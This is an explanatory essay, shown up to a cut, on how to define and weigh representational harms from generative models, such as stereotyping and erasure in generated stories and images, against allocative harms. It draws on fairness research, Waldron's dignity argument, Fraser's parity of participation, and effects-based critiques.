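# How much representational harms from generative models matter, and how to weigh them against allocative and catastrophic harms

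## What representational harm is and what giving it a size involves

Representational harm is harm that a computer system does through the way it portrays a social group, for example by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning took up the term around 2017 to distinguish it from allocative harm, which a system does when it unfairly withholds a job, a loan or another resource or opportunity. Generative models write text and make images on request, so portrayals of people are a large part of what they produce. Some people would weigh representational harm alongside lost jobs and loans, while others think it trivial next to catastrophic harm (death, injury or destruction on a very large scale). It is unclear whether there is a principled way to decide how large it is.

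Given the start of a story in which a pig announces that it must go to the river, the open model OLMo 3 continued that on arriving "it gazed at the rippling waters and sighed contentedly". This sentence insults nobody and, on its own, does no harm to a child who hears it at bedtime. The problem shows only across many stories. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) reports that when six models were given prompts of this form, feminine characters appeared in 2.2 per cent of 23,800 stories and masculine ones in 40.6 per cent, a pattern the paper calls erasure. Parents and teachers can already order illustrated stories from tools such as Google's Gemini Storybook (UW News, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, 2026). Anyone who wants to say how bad the pattern is must first decide what the harm is and who suffers it.

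### Where the term comes from

The terms "allocative harm" and "representational harm" go back to a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and to a keynote Crawford gave that year at a large machine-learning conference. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her definitions. Allocative harm occurs when a system gives or withholds an opportunity or resource; her example was a bank's software that keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms "occur when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone is denied a resource. By her definition, then, representational harm is a harm in its own right, not only an early warning of harms such as refused loans.

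In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) give an example of representational harm without allocative harm. An algorithm wrongly labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant may think worse of themselves because of the label.

Representational and allocative harms often occur together. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for names that sound Black brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant may see those advertisements and reject the applicant because of the stereotype. Anyone measuring these harms could easily count the lost job twice, once under each heading. According to Packt Hub's summary of the keynote, Crawford described allocative harm as immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harm as long-term, diffuse, hard to formalise and at the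 root of allocative harm. If that is right, some measurable allocative harm results from representational harm that people can't count.

For some years the distinction between representational and allocative harm was a little academic. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) notes that until recently most high-stakes systems predicted or classified, and so shaped access to jobs, housing and credit. Cases of representational harm were much rarer, but generative models are quickly changing that.

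The usual types of representational harm come from lists such as the one in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which concerns software that tags photographs, but the types also apply to generative models. Stereotyping relies on an overgeneralised belief about a group, as when a system tags female doctors as nurses. Demeaning suggests that members of a group deserve less respect than other people, as in the notorious case of Google Photos tagging a picture of Black people as "gorillas". Erasing means failing to recognise a group or the things bound up with its identity, as when a system finds no person in a photograph of someone wearing a hijab. Katzman and colleagues treat these as harms to the group's standing in society, and through it to all of the group's members. They treat denying people the chance to identify themselves differently.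 Software that assigns a gender to a stranger's face harms that individual, and affects the group only through the pattern of such assignments.

The types overlap. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image models, found that a request for a bride in an Indian marriage produced only North Indian ceremonies, and classified this as stereotyping. *From Fair Representation* defines erasure to include giving one group the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, and the Indian wedding seems to fit that definition too. Fixing one type can also worsen another. Katzman and colleagues note that removing tags tied to a group, so that no one can misapply them, may leave the group invisible. Similarly, calling the pig in the story "it" avoids a gender stereotype, but stories full of "it" have hardly any female characters. A model's stereotyping score can therefore improve while its portrayals get no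 better.

### What a system does with words, and what follows

Much of the literature uses "harm" both for what a system outputs and for what that output does to people. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory, which J. L. Austin set out in a 1962 book, treats saying something as a way of doing something. When a dinner guest says "Can you pass the salt?", saying the words is the locutionary act. The request the guest makes by saying them is the illocutionary act, and its illocutionary effect is that somebody now has a request to answer. If someone then passes the salt, that is a perlocutionary effect, a result in the world.

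Corvi and colleagues classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutionary acts. These are things a system does with words, and a careful reader can find them in a transcript. They classify representational harm itself as a perlocutionary effect, which occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, one that distributes power, status and opportunities unequally.

Their definitions of the types are tighter than the older ones:

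- To stereotype is to present a group's members as like one another and unlike other people, and to treat the shared trait as a sign of genuine membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" does all of this. Flattering generalisations count as well, so a check for negative sentiment would miss some of them.
- To demean is to set a group apart and lower it, without making any trait a sign of membership.
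- To erase is to flatten differences that matter within a hierarchy, for instance by declaring that bisexuality isn't real.

Katzman and colleagues thought that denying people the opportunity to self-identify could lead to the other types of representational harm. Corvi and colleagues instead treat it as an effect of outputs that assign a person to a group.

Measurement improves considerably when evaluators separate what a system does with words from how those words affect people. A count of stereotyping sentences shows how often a system produces them, but not whether anyone believed them, minded them or acted on them. Corvi and colleagues make this point about an item from an earlier list of harms, the loss of people's ability to take part in public debate. Evaluators can't detect that loss by inspecting outputs, so Corvi and colleagues suggest studying how people behave over time under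 different experimental conditions.

The account has a weakness, though. Corvi and colleagues hold that changes in what people believe or feel may come at the moment of output or afterwards, but that the output itself entrenches a hierarchy, because reproducing a picture of the hierarchy is enough to entrench it. Read strictly, this makes some harm follow from the act by definition, so even a demeaning story that nobody ever opens would do some harm. People who think that harm needs a victim will object to that. Even those who accept it learn only that harm has occurred, not how much.

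The account also has trouble with the pig example, because it applies to particular utterances, and no single story about a pig called "it" performs an erasing act. Corvi and colleagues say the account would need adapting to deal with patterns across many outputs.

### The parts of magnitude

The magnitude of a harm is its size, and for a portrayal that size has several parts. Suppose that a demeaning portrayal turns up in a share *p* of a model's outputs, that people view those outputs *n* times, that each viewing of the portrayal has an average effect *e*, and that the effect lasts for a time *t*. The effect might be a measurable change in belief or behaviour (pragmatic harm) or the distress of meeting the portrayal (experiential harm). Then a first estimate of the total is

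*p × n × e × t*

Some invented figures show how much the estimate depends on how long the effect lasts. Ten million viewings at a rate of 2 per cent make 200,000 exposures. If each one moves a viewer by a thousandth of a point on some attitude scale for a day, the total is 200 point-days. If the shift lasts a year, the total is 73,000 point-days, which is 365 times as large. An audit of outputs can measure the rate, *p*, for the prompts the auditors chose, and a company's logs could supply the number of viewings, *n*, but neither measures how long the shift lasts.

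The formula is crude because it assumes that a tenth exposure adds as much as the first, when repetition might instead compound the effect or weaken it. It also doesn't show who bears the harm. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, want anyone setting priorities to consider how impacts are distributed across populations, as well as how common and severe they are. Aggregation, the adding up of harms to different people, can mislead in both directions. In an example from Chien and Danks, a tiny drop in each person's likelihood of applying for a certain job may not call for action in any individual case, yet may add up to a visible loss of applications and hires across a group. Conversely, a portrayal that badly discourages one person harms that person even if the group's figures don't change.

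The formula may also leave out part of the harm entirely. Some people hold that a demeaning portrayal wrongs those it portrays even if it changes no one's mind and upsets no one. In that case *e* is zero, so the product is zero however many people see the portrayal. A wrong that does not depend on effects would still exist, and no experiment on audiences could measure its size.

Giving a representational harm a size can mean ranking it, comparing it with a threshold, or putting a number on it, depending on the decision to be made. A ranking shows which harms are worse but not by how much, which is enough for a team choosing what to fix first. A threshold marks the point at which somebody must act. Truong and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that produces offensive content 1 per cent of the time, which might be acceptable in a general assistant but rule out the release of a mental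 health service. A number on a common scale, such as money, is the most demanding measure. A regulator needs one to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it, or against a small probability of disaster. People can agree that one portrayal is worse than another, or that both are unacceptable, without having such a number.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for harm in *StereoTales*. They searched stories from 23 models for traits that appear together more often than chance would predict, and asked 247 people how far they agreed that each pairing reinforces a harmful stereotype. They counted a pairing as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The pairing of high income with being Jewish, which 10 of the models produced, met this threshold. The rule is open and easy to repeat, and it is stricter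 than many would choose. But a higher median shows only that raters were surer a pairing was harmful, and they may have been very sure of a minor harm. The raters also all lived in the United Kingdom, although the stories were in ten languages.

### What people measure now

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 257 computing papers and extracted 791 measures meant to check AI systems against ethical principles. They linked 198 of these to allocative harm and 104 to representational harm. The 104 cover training data, models and outputs, but none covers what happens between an output and its user. The reviewers found no case in the collection where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 26.9 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

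Some of this is an artefact of how the reviewers sorted papers. They generally followed each paper's own framing, and questionnaires about whether people feel dehumanised by an AI system ended up under interpersonal harm. The database search also stopped at August 2023, so it misses most of the work on today's generative models. StereoTales, for example, consults human judges, but asking judges to rate pairings in the abstract is different from measuring readers' attitudes before and after a story.

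Rismani and colleagues mention a rule-of-thumb threshold for allocative harm, which is that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most advantaged group. Truong and colleagues examined three widely used metrics for stereotypes in generated text and found no such threshold in any of them. One metric counts words that mark a group as different from the norm, another measures the distance between two distributions of sentiment scores, and the third averages emotion ratings that psychologists gave to individual words. Nobody knows how to convert a score on one metric into a score on another, so the three can't support even a common ranking.

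Practitioners who need to measure representational harms struggle to find suitable tools. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on large language models, between June and August 2024. The interviewees knew of many public datasets and benchmarks, but no more than one or two of them used any given instrument. Many questioned the instruments' validity. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. All 12 had rejected instruments that did not fit their own system. A general list of racial stereotypes, for example, may have little to do with what a workplace assistant is likely to write. Scores were also hard to interpret, and one interviewee asked, "when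 will this number become problematic?"

Interviewees were also short of time and incentives. Some put off measuring any harm for which they saw no remedy, and some reported having less reason to measure representational harm than, for example, differences in how well a product works for different users. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues sent 73 cold emails that yielded one interview, and they suspect that people who had run into difficulties were overrepresented among their interviewees. Still, the interviews suggest that when a company reports no representational harm, it may be because nobody there had the time or the instruments to look for it.

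Better instruments would not settle what should be measured, and people hold three main positions on that question. The first is that demeaning portrayals damage people's equal standing, their acceptance by others as full and equal members of society, whether or not they change anyone in the audience. The second is that the harm is exactly as large as the portrayals' effects on people. The third is that even if representational harm is real, catastrophic risks should come first, because attention and money are limited and catastrophic outcomes would be so much worse.

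## The view that demeaning portrayals injure people's equal standing

The idea that a portrayal can lower people's standing, whatever it does to their feelings, is much older than the computing literature on representational harm. It comes largely from lawyers who wanted the law to deal with group libel, a published attack on the reputation of a whole social group. Ordinary libel law lets a defamed individual sue, but a leaflet accusing all Jews of murder names no individual, so perhaps nobody can sue over it.

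### Riesman's argument from unequal power

In 1942 David Riesman, a lawyer and later a famous sociologist, published "Democracy and Defamation", three articles in the *Columbia Law Review*, the first on the control of group libel. Rosenberg (1989), in *Another History of Free Speech*, describes them as an attempt to make defamation law useful against fascism. Riesman observed that powerful business and political leaders are "relatively unaffected by what is said about them". When such people defame a group without money or organisation, the attack can overwhelm it. So the same words can do far more damage to some targets than to others.

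Riesman thought people lacked the equality assumed by the usual liberal answer to a bad portrayal, which is that its targets should reply and the truth will win in the marketplace of ideas. In another 1942 article, he gave the example of the Ford Motor Company, where the head of public relations and a man on the shop floor could hardly meet in a "free and open encounter". He concluded that policy on speech had to be selective and name the groups that needed protection. He also thought the state should help these groups to speak, for instance by opening schools and courthouses for their meetings.

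Riesman's point about power implies that the size of the harm depends partly on how vulnerable the target is. But he was mostly worried about who would win the political struggles of his time. If a leaflet against a trade union had changed nothing for the union or its members, he might not have counted it as an injury. So the claim that the injury is to standing itself needs a further argument.

### Waldron on dignity and assurance

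The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave an argument for this view in lectures at Harvard in 2009. The published text of the lectures, *Dignity and Defamation*, defends the hate speech laws that most democracies have, and Waldron made the same argument again in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012).

By "dignity", Waldron means something closer to a rank, the status of a member of society in good standing, than to the worth that philosophers often say every human being has and nobody can take away. Other people have to uphold this status, so they can also damage it. Such damage is called a dignitary harm, an injury to a person's claim to be treated with respect, whether or not the person also loses money or health.

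This view doesn't require people to admire one another. Waldron borrows a distinction between appraisal respect, which depends on what someone has done, and recognition respect, which is due to everyone, including criminals. A voter who despises a president withholds only appraisal respect. Waldron also recalls a case from the late 1970s in which an English judge jailed a man for covering the streets of Leamington Spa with posters that denied Black Britons recognition respect by depicting them as apes.

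Waldron takes from John Rawls the idea of a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the basic principles of justice and knows that everyone else accepts them. This knowledge gives people what Waldron calls assurance. Someone who leaves home in the morning can count on strangers not to humiliate her or turn her away. The assurance is mostly unspoken. No shop needs a sign reading "Muslims Welcome", so people who might otherwise feel unwanted can forget about the matter. Waldron compares assurance to street lighting, a public good that benefits each person who walks under it. But assurance can't be provided by a utility company, because it depends on what millions of people do, and chiefly on their not undermining it.

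Visible defamation undermines this assurance by making people doubt what they used to take for granted. After a few racist signs go up, a father who wants to take his family for a walk has to think about whether to go. Waldron thinks a handful of incidents can do disproportionate damage because the assurance was so diffuse. He quotes a historian of the Ku Klux Klan who found people still speaking in subdued voices about a cross burned in a nearby field years before. The displays also let bigots find one another. The Nazi leader who planned a march through Skokie, a suburb of Chicago, said he wanted to get antisemites "to come out of the woodwork".

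Waldron argues that no state can enforce its laws without the voluntary help of most citizens, so signs matter even if the police and the courts do their job. When soldiers had to escort Black pupils into a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, the armed escort did not amount to an assurance.

In Waldron's argument, a poster can injure its targets' standing without converting anyone, if it leaves them unable to rely on being treated as equals. He distinguishes this injury from offence. He would tolerate cartoons of Muhammad that deeply offend Muslims, but not a published claim that all Muslims are terrorists. He admits that the line is delicate and that attacks on dignity are bound to hurt. He thinks the hurt matters, but not that it is what makes group libel wrong.

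This argument still includes a factual claim. Waldron says that assurance "evaporates" when racist signs and leaflets deface a society, though he declines to argue that hate speech laws reduce discrimination or violence. He bases the claim about assurance on history and on judges such as Brian Dickson, the Canadian chief justice, who wrote in 1990 that targets of hate propaganda may avoid other people or try to blend in with the majority. Better evidence would come from surveys that asked members of a minority, before and after a spate of leaflets, how they expected strangers to treat them. Surveys would be unnecessary if a public insult lowered a person's rank in itself, much as Corvi and colleagues hold that an output in itself entrenches a hierarchy. But then it is hard to say how having lowered standing differs from having been wronged, and the size of the harm again remains unknown.

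### Parity of participation and the argument over accuracy

Waldron writes about swastikas and burning crosses, but most of what generative models produce is much milder. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser offers a broader test, parity of participation. She says justice requires arrangements that let all adults deal with one another as peers. For that, people need enough material resources and a society without institutionalised norms that systematically depreciate some kinds of people.

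A person can have money without equal standing, or the reverse. Fraser's example is a Black banker on Wall Street who has plenty of money but can't get a taxi to stop for him. Conversely, a firm that moves its factory abroad for profit may ruin its workers financially without anyone thinking less of them. Fraser's test thus supports Crawford's view that representational harm is a harm in its own right, and implies that paying people more would not by itself fix it.

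Her test also shows why hurt feelings are a poor guide to who is owed a remedy. White supremacists may feel real distress at living alongside people they think inferior, but any remedy would subordinate somebody else, so they have no claim to one.

Severin Engelmann and Daniel Susser apply this test to generative models in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*. Much research on how models depict cultures treats the problem as one of accuracy. Researchers survey a group or use existing survey data, tune a model towards the answers, and score how closely its outputs match them. Engelmann and Susser accept that an inaccurate portrayal can be a useful warning sign, but they deny that accuracy is the right test. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the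 American workforce of the time, but they arguably strengthened an association that keeps women in jobs with lower status and pay.

Waldron also gives the example of a hotel sign reading "Christians only", which may describe the hotel's policy accurately. The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, campaigned against such signs as well as against the refusals of service, because it did not want Jews to have to live among the signs.

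Inaccurate portrayals do not always subordinate people. If a model puts the wrong flowers in a picture of a Norwegian wedding, Norwegians may find it silly, but the mistake seems unlikely to lower them in anyone's eyes. A similar mistake about a people whom outsiders have long treated as exotic and interchangeable might well lower that people's standing. When an image model draws every Indian wedding as a North Indian one, the question for Engelmann and Susser is whether the error helps to place some Indians below others, or Indians below other people.

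This leaves developers without an obvious rule for whether a model should draw as many female surgeons as male ones, whatever the real proportion. Engelmann and Susser see a case for deliberately inaccurate pictures of this kind, but they also see harms to reliability and trust, and they want the public to decide. Asking what the user wanted may remove some of the difficulty. A user who asks what share of surgeons are women needs the true figure. But a request for a picture of a surgeon isn't a request for a statistic, and no single picture could show the proportion accurately. Accuracy gives little guidance there, so it seems reasonable to ask how the pictures affect people's standing.

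### What makes one portrayal worse than another

If the harm is to standing, its size depends first on how secure the group's standing was, not on how many people are upset. Waldron points out that governments stopped prosecuting people for insulting them once the state was strong enough to withstand the insults. He doubts that minorities are that secure, and calls their place as equals in the United States "a recent and fragile achievement". The harm also depends on history, since a swastika recalls murders that some people's parents or grandparents lived through. On this view, a contemptuous joke about Roma does more harm than a similar joke about bankers, even if both annoy their targets equally.

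Visibility and permanence also count. The law has traditionally treated libel, which is written or pictured, as worse than slander, which is spoken. An English court reasoned similarly in 1727 that a man who exposes himself in the street offends only the people present, who can look away, whereas an obscene book "goes all over the kingdom". Waldron likewise worries less about an insult in the heat of the moment than about words that people have to live among. By that standard, a demeaning reply in a chat that the user then closes does less harm than the same words in a schoolbook.

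Waldron's account of assurance implies that a message's apparent authority matters, though he doesn't list it as a separate factor. People lose their assurance because of what a message suggests about how others will treat them. In 1919 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes could dismiss a pamphlet as "a silly leaflet by an unknown man". The same claims in an official textbook would suggest that many people, including some who run schools, agreed with them. Fraser's emphasis on institutionalised norms has a similar implication. A model's output sounds calm and competent, and it comes from a product that a large company sells and a school may have adopted. Readers could take it for a summary of common knowledge, though it would take experiments to show whether they do.

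The severity of a demeaning portrayal also depends on what it denies about people. Waldron describes a range of claims that an opponent of a discrimination law might make. The mildest is that governments need not show equal concern for everyone. Next is a racial theory on which some groups are inferior, then the claim that members of a group are no better than animals, and finally the claim that they are like rats or cockroaches, animals that people exterminate. Waldron uses this range to decide what a law should forbid, but it also works as a rough ranking of how severe portrayals are.

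Unlike the terms of the formula *p × n × e × t*, these factors don't simply multiply. One burning cross that the whole town knows about may damage assurance more than ten thousand private viewings of a nasty picture, and the first cross may matter far more than the tenth.

### Whether a skew in private outputs can injure public standing

It is doubtful whether a statistical skew can injure people's equal standing. Feminine characters hardly appear in the children's stories, for example, but a parent who reads just one of them aloud has no reason to notice that anyone is missing.

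Waldron's argument fits this case badly. A hateful poster threatens an assurance that consists of what people know about each other, because everyone can see the poster and knows that everyone else can too. A million families reading different stories on their own tablets have no such common knowledge. Waldron is also concerned with express denials of basic equality, and a shortage of female pigs is far from a denial that girls have rights. Finally, he describes hateful displays as aimed at the assurance, but nobody is trying to send girls a message with these stories.

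Some outputs do become public. People put them in advertisements, picture books and slides, where patterns in a model's output become part of what everyone sees. Waldron allows that individual choices can add up to a public impression, and that the accepted vocabulary of a culture can become part of its environment. A skew can also become common knowledge when somebody counts the characters and a newspaper reports the result. But parents who read that report learn about software and its training text, and it is unclear what a girl could infer from it about whether her neighbours accept her as an equal.

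Fraser's test suits the case better, because a pattern of cultural value can be institutionalised without anyone putting up a sign. If schools, publishers and advertisers all rely on a few models with the same habits, those habits might amount to such a pattern. Engelmann and Susser say that unequal associations and omissions give a *prima facie* reason to worry about this. Somebody would still have to show, with evidence of its effects, that the pattern makes it harder for women or girls to take part in social life as peers. The view's case is therefore strong against a demeaning picture that someone displays in public, but much weaker against a mild skew that stays on private screens, at least until there is evidence of what the skew does.

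A chatbot that insults a user's ethnic group in a conversation with her is an intermediate case. Nobody else sees the insult, but she may reasonably suspect that the model learned it from what many people have written.

### Free-speech objections

The best-known objection to Waldron comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose argument Waldron sets out at length. Dworkin holds that a majority may fairly impose a law on people who oppose it only if they had a chance to speak as well as vote. If the state forbids racists to say why they oppose a law against housing discrimination, it undermines its justification for making them obey that law. On his view, banning the defamation of a minority would therefore weaken the legitimacy of laws that protect that minority from discrimination.

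Dworkin told Waldron that Britain may enforce its discrimination laws even though it also bans stirring up racial hatred, but with "a deficit in legitimacy". He did not mean that a British landlord who turns away South Asian tenants has no duty to obey those laws, as a literal reading of his argument would imply. Waldron replies that the deficit is tiny, because hate speech laws usually cover only the most vicious forms of expression. The British offence of stirring up racial hatred requires words that are threatening, abusive or insulting, and an Australian statute exempts reasonable statements made in good faith for academic, artistic or other public purposes, so a racist can nearly always find a lawful way to express the gist of his opinion.

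Waldron also argues that some debates are over, including the one about basic racial equality, and that cutting them off does little damage to legitimacy. This seems the riskier reply, since somebody has to declare that a debate has ended. Waldron concedes the danger and says he would not want the argument used by someone who thought the debate about socialism was over. Timing mattered in a Canadian case. In 1997 Hugh Owens placed an advertisement in a Saskatoon newspaper for a bumper sticker that cited Bible passages against homosexuality. A board of inquiry ordered him and the newspaper to pay $1,500 to three gay men who had complained. An appeal court reversed the decision, partly because Canada was still debating the place of sexual identity in its law when the advertisement appeared. If such judgments depend on the state of a national debate, a ranking of demeaning portrayals may need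 revising every decade or so.

Other critics of speech restrictions raise different objections. Robert Post argues that a state that forbids an idea stops being democratic towards the people who hold it. Edwin Baker argues that people must be free to express their values in words, even values they are not allowed to act on. Waldron replies to Baker that words can also destroy things of value, and that the importance of self-expression doesn't show otherwise. Geoffrey Stone objects that restrictions based on content distort public debate. Waldron agrees that they change it, since that is their purpose, but questions whether unregulated debate leads to truth.

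A more practical worry is that officials will misuse the power. Waldron thinks that democracies have mostly administered these laws responsibly. But Illinois used its group libel law against Jehovah's Witnesses before using it against the white supremacist in *Beauharnais v. Illinois*, the 1952 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld the law. Riesman's selective policy would have required even more trust in officials. According to Rosenberg, Riesman was ready to forbid employers to make anti-union speeches and wanted policymakers to judge which social forces favoured democracy.

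These objections concern what a state may forbid, so Dworkin could be entirely right and the posters could still be a serious injury. The objections also have less force when a company changes its own model than when a legislature orders the change. A developer that stops its image model from drawing Black men as criminals doesn't silence any voter, and the model's pictures don't reveal any citizen's values, except perhaps those of a user who asked for them.

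### Disagreement within groups, and the missing number

Members of a group often disagree about what demeans them. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Jews, Group Libel, and Free Speech*, quotes a columnist in London's *Jewish Chronicle* who in 1932 opposed a law against defaming a people or race. The columnist asked which charges the courts would hear, and said surely not small talk about Jewish character or caricatures on the stage. He mocked "our touchy coreligionists in America" for getting *The Merchant of Venice* removed from some school curricula. Avi-Yonah finds a lasting difference between American Jewish organisations, keen to use the law, and the leaders of British Jewry, wary of it.

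The disagreement is a practical problem for developers. Engelmann and Susser note that a company which consults a community still chooses whom to invite, what they may discuss and whether their answers change anything. Training a model on human ratings then usually averages the answers into a single score, which hides the views of a minority within the minority community. The model may then promote a version of the culture that the community's more powerful members prefer.

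Fraser's partial answer is that a group's own opinion does not settle the matter. A religious minority, for instance, cannot demand recognition for practices that subordinate its women. Claimants must show that a portrayal or a norm stops people from taking part as peers, and others may argue back. Waldron's narrow focus also helps, since Jews who disagreed about Shylock would have found it easier to agree about "Christians only". But disagreement seems likely to grow as portrayals get milder, and most of the outputs that worry researchers are mild.

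The remaining objection is that the view doesn't put a number on these harms. Fraser accepts this. She says parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", so people have to argue about it in public. Her defenders can fairly reply that many serious judgments are made this way, and that European judges already decide whether an insult to a group is severe enough to count without measuring it numerically. The factors above are also enough to rank some cases. A dehumanising picture of a persecuted minority in a state schoolbook is worse than the same picture in a private chat, and worse than a rude picture of bankers in the same schoolbook.

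But the ranking has large gaps. It does not determine whether a vicious insult that one person sees is worse than a slight that millions hardly notice, or how many of either would be as bad as a refused loan. Some defenders of the view would say that no such number exists, because dignity cannot be traded off against other goods.

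## The view that portrayals matter through what they do to people

Other people think that researchers could, at least in principle, put a number on how bad a portrayal is, because it is only as bad as its effects on people. The harm from a demeaning picture could include a lost job or a spoiled afternoon. On this view, a picture that makes no difference to anybody's life has harmed nobody, even if it is ugly or stupid.

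### Why evidence comes before size

In *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, Simpson (2013), a critic of Waldron, gives the best argument for asking for evidence first. Simpson argues that obvious cases of damage don't show that hateful speech in general does harm because of what it says. Shouting homophobic abuse into someone's ear may burst the eardrum, and threatening a colleague for months may cause severe distress, but neither case establishes the general claim. Until someone shows such harm, Simpson thinks the other reasons for restricting hateful speech stay weak, for instance that it is wrong or that its targets deserve compensation for hurt feelings. Any law has drawbacks and can be misused, and these problems could easily outweigh a reason based on rudeness alone.

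Simpson also distinguishes treating people as inferior from making them inferior. Suppose a bigot insults a mixed-ethnicity couple in a place where the law and the neighbours treat them as equals. He has failed to respect them, but he hasn't lowered their rank, which depends on many other people and institutions. Where a group does have a low rank, hate speech might be a major cause of it, a minor cause or merely a symptom. Simpson argues that Waldron's points about assurance don't establish which. Even Bousquet, who defends the dignity approach in *Words That Harm*, concedes that the approach faces "significant causal challenges".

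The same doubt applies to generative models. A model that keeps depicting nurses as women learned to do so from human text and pictures, so its output may reflect a hierarchy without adding to it. Chien and Danks complain that many definitions of representational harm describe an association between outputs and social problems but leave the causation implicit.

Simpson is writing about laws that punish speakers, though, and his demand for proof, like the free-speech objections, has less force when a developer changes its own model. A lack of evidence also doesn't show that a harm is zero. Rismani and colleagues found that most measures of representational harm were mathematical or statistical, while those of allocative harm more often used people's own reports or behaviour. People who hold this view should therefore treat the effects of many portrayals as unknown rather than harmless.

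### A common unit

If only effects matter, a demeaning picture and a refused loan can be compared on the same scale. Berndt (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, analyses the wrong of discrimination by comparing the victim's actual situation with the one she would otherwise have been in. An analyst could make the same comparison for the picture and the loan, asking how much worse each made the person's life, though the answers might be very rough.

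By this comparison, some harms are smaller than they look. If a teacher used a model's stereotyped picture of a nurse but would otherwise have used a stock photograph with the same stereotype, the model made almost no difference to the pupils.

A view that adds up effects can still give some people's losses more weight than others'. In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2006) defends a version on which a loss matters more the worse off the person is, and its weight also depends on what the person deserves. On this version, contempt for Roma is worse than contempt for bankers because it is likely to harm Roma more and they are worse off to begin with. This explanation doesn't need to treat standing as a separate good.

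The view also covers harms where nobody has been insulted. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw profiles of real people mixed with profiles whose AI-generated faces earlier raters had found very attractive. They put 72.5 per cent of the real candidates through to interview, compared with 77.4 per cent of the same candidates among participants who had seen only unretouched photographs. The generated faces were, if anything, flattering, so a theory of demeaning portrayals hardly applies to them. But if recruiters reacted in the same way, real applicants would lose interviews. The experiment used a single session and unusually attractive faces, so its figures do not measure the effect of ordinary output.

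### Which effects count

People who agree that only effects matter still disagree about which effects to include. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. For example, a manager might come to believe that women are warm but not very competent, feel protective towards them, and then promote fewer of them. Experiential harm is the bad feeling, such as shame, irritation or distress, that people report when they encounter the stereotype. The two don't always occur together. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on image-search errors, women reported distress, but beliefs hardly changed.

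At least one effect has no obvious place in this division. Women who hear that a mathematics exam will reveal their ability may do worse on it because of the stereotype about women and mathematics. A woman might get a lower mark this way without feeling upset or changing her attitude to women in general. Wang and colleagues mention this effect but say that their experiments do not capture it.

It is also debatable whether a changed belief is a harm or only a step towards one. Suppose a man reads a chatbot's story and comes to think less of Somalis, but never meets one or votes on anything that affects them. This is a pragmatic harm by the definition above, but only a risk of harm if harm means that someone's life goes worse. The narrower definition seems better for adding up totals, because it avoids counting a lost job twice, once as the belief that led to it and again as the loss itself.

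Chien and Danks argue instead that representational harm lies in changes to how people think and feel about a group, including their own. Nearly all the definitions they surveyed pointed to observable behaviour, such as discrimination or violence. They call such definitions behaviourist and argue that behaviour is a sign of the harm, not the harm itself. In one of their examples, a user asks ChatGPT to name some famous soccer stars and the answer includes only men. A girl who reads it might stop imagining a career in the sport but keep playing every week, with no visible change in her behaviour for years.

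They add that the same behaviour can have different causes. Violence against a group might come from stress, pressure to conform or a loss of contact between groups, and each would need a different remedy. Flattering stereotypes can do harm that only their targets notice, as when members of a supposed model minority feel stressed because they can't live up to the reputation.

Research on prejudice offers some support for this. Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken, in *Legitimating racial discrimination*, pooled 57 studies and found only a moderate relation between racial attitudes and discrimination. Emotional prejudices were about twice as closely related to discrimination as beliefs were. A researcher who asked only whether a portrayal had changed people's beliefs could easily miss a more important change in their emotions.

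Psychologists have questionnaires for many of these inner changes, including scales for social anxiety, decision regret and feelings of inadequacy. Chien and Danks admit that the scales are hard to use. A self-esteem score doesn't measure the anxiety or depression that low self-esteem may bring. Researchers would also have to question people before and after they used a chatbot, perhaps follow them for decades, and then trace a change to a particular conversation. Chien and Danks therefore expect that researchers will often have to infer inner changes from behaviour.

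Their own definition also covers changes in thought and feeling that "potentially result in harm", which suggests that the change is not always itself the harm. They could make their case by saying only that distress and narrowed ambitions make a person's life worse, whether or not anyone can see them.

### From an output to a lost job

A stereotyped output can harm people through a chain of effects. Someone reads the output, the reader's belief shifts, the belief affects a decision, and a member of the stereotyped group loses an opportunity. Usually only a fraction of cases at each step lead to the next, and these fractions multiply, so the share of outputs that lead to a lost opportunity is smaller than the fraction at any single step.

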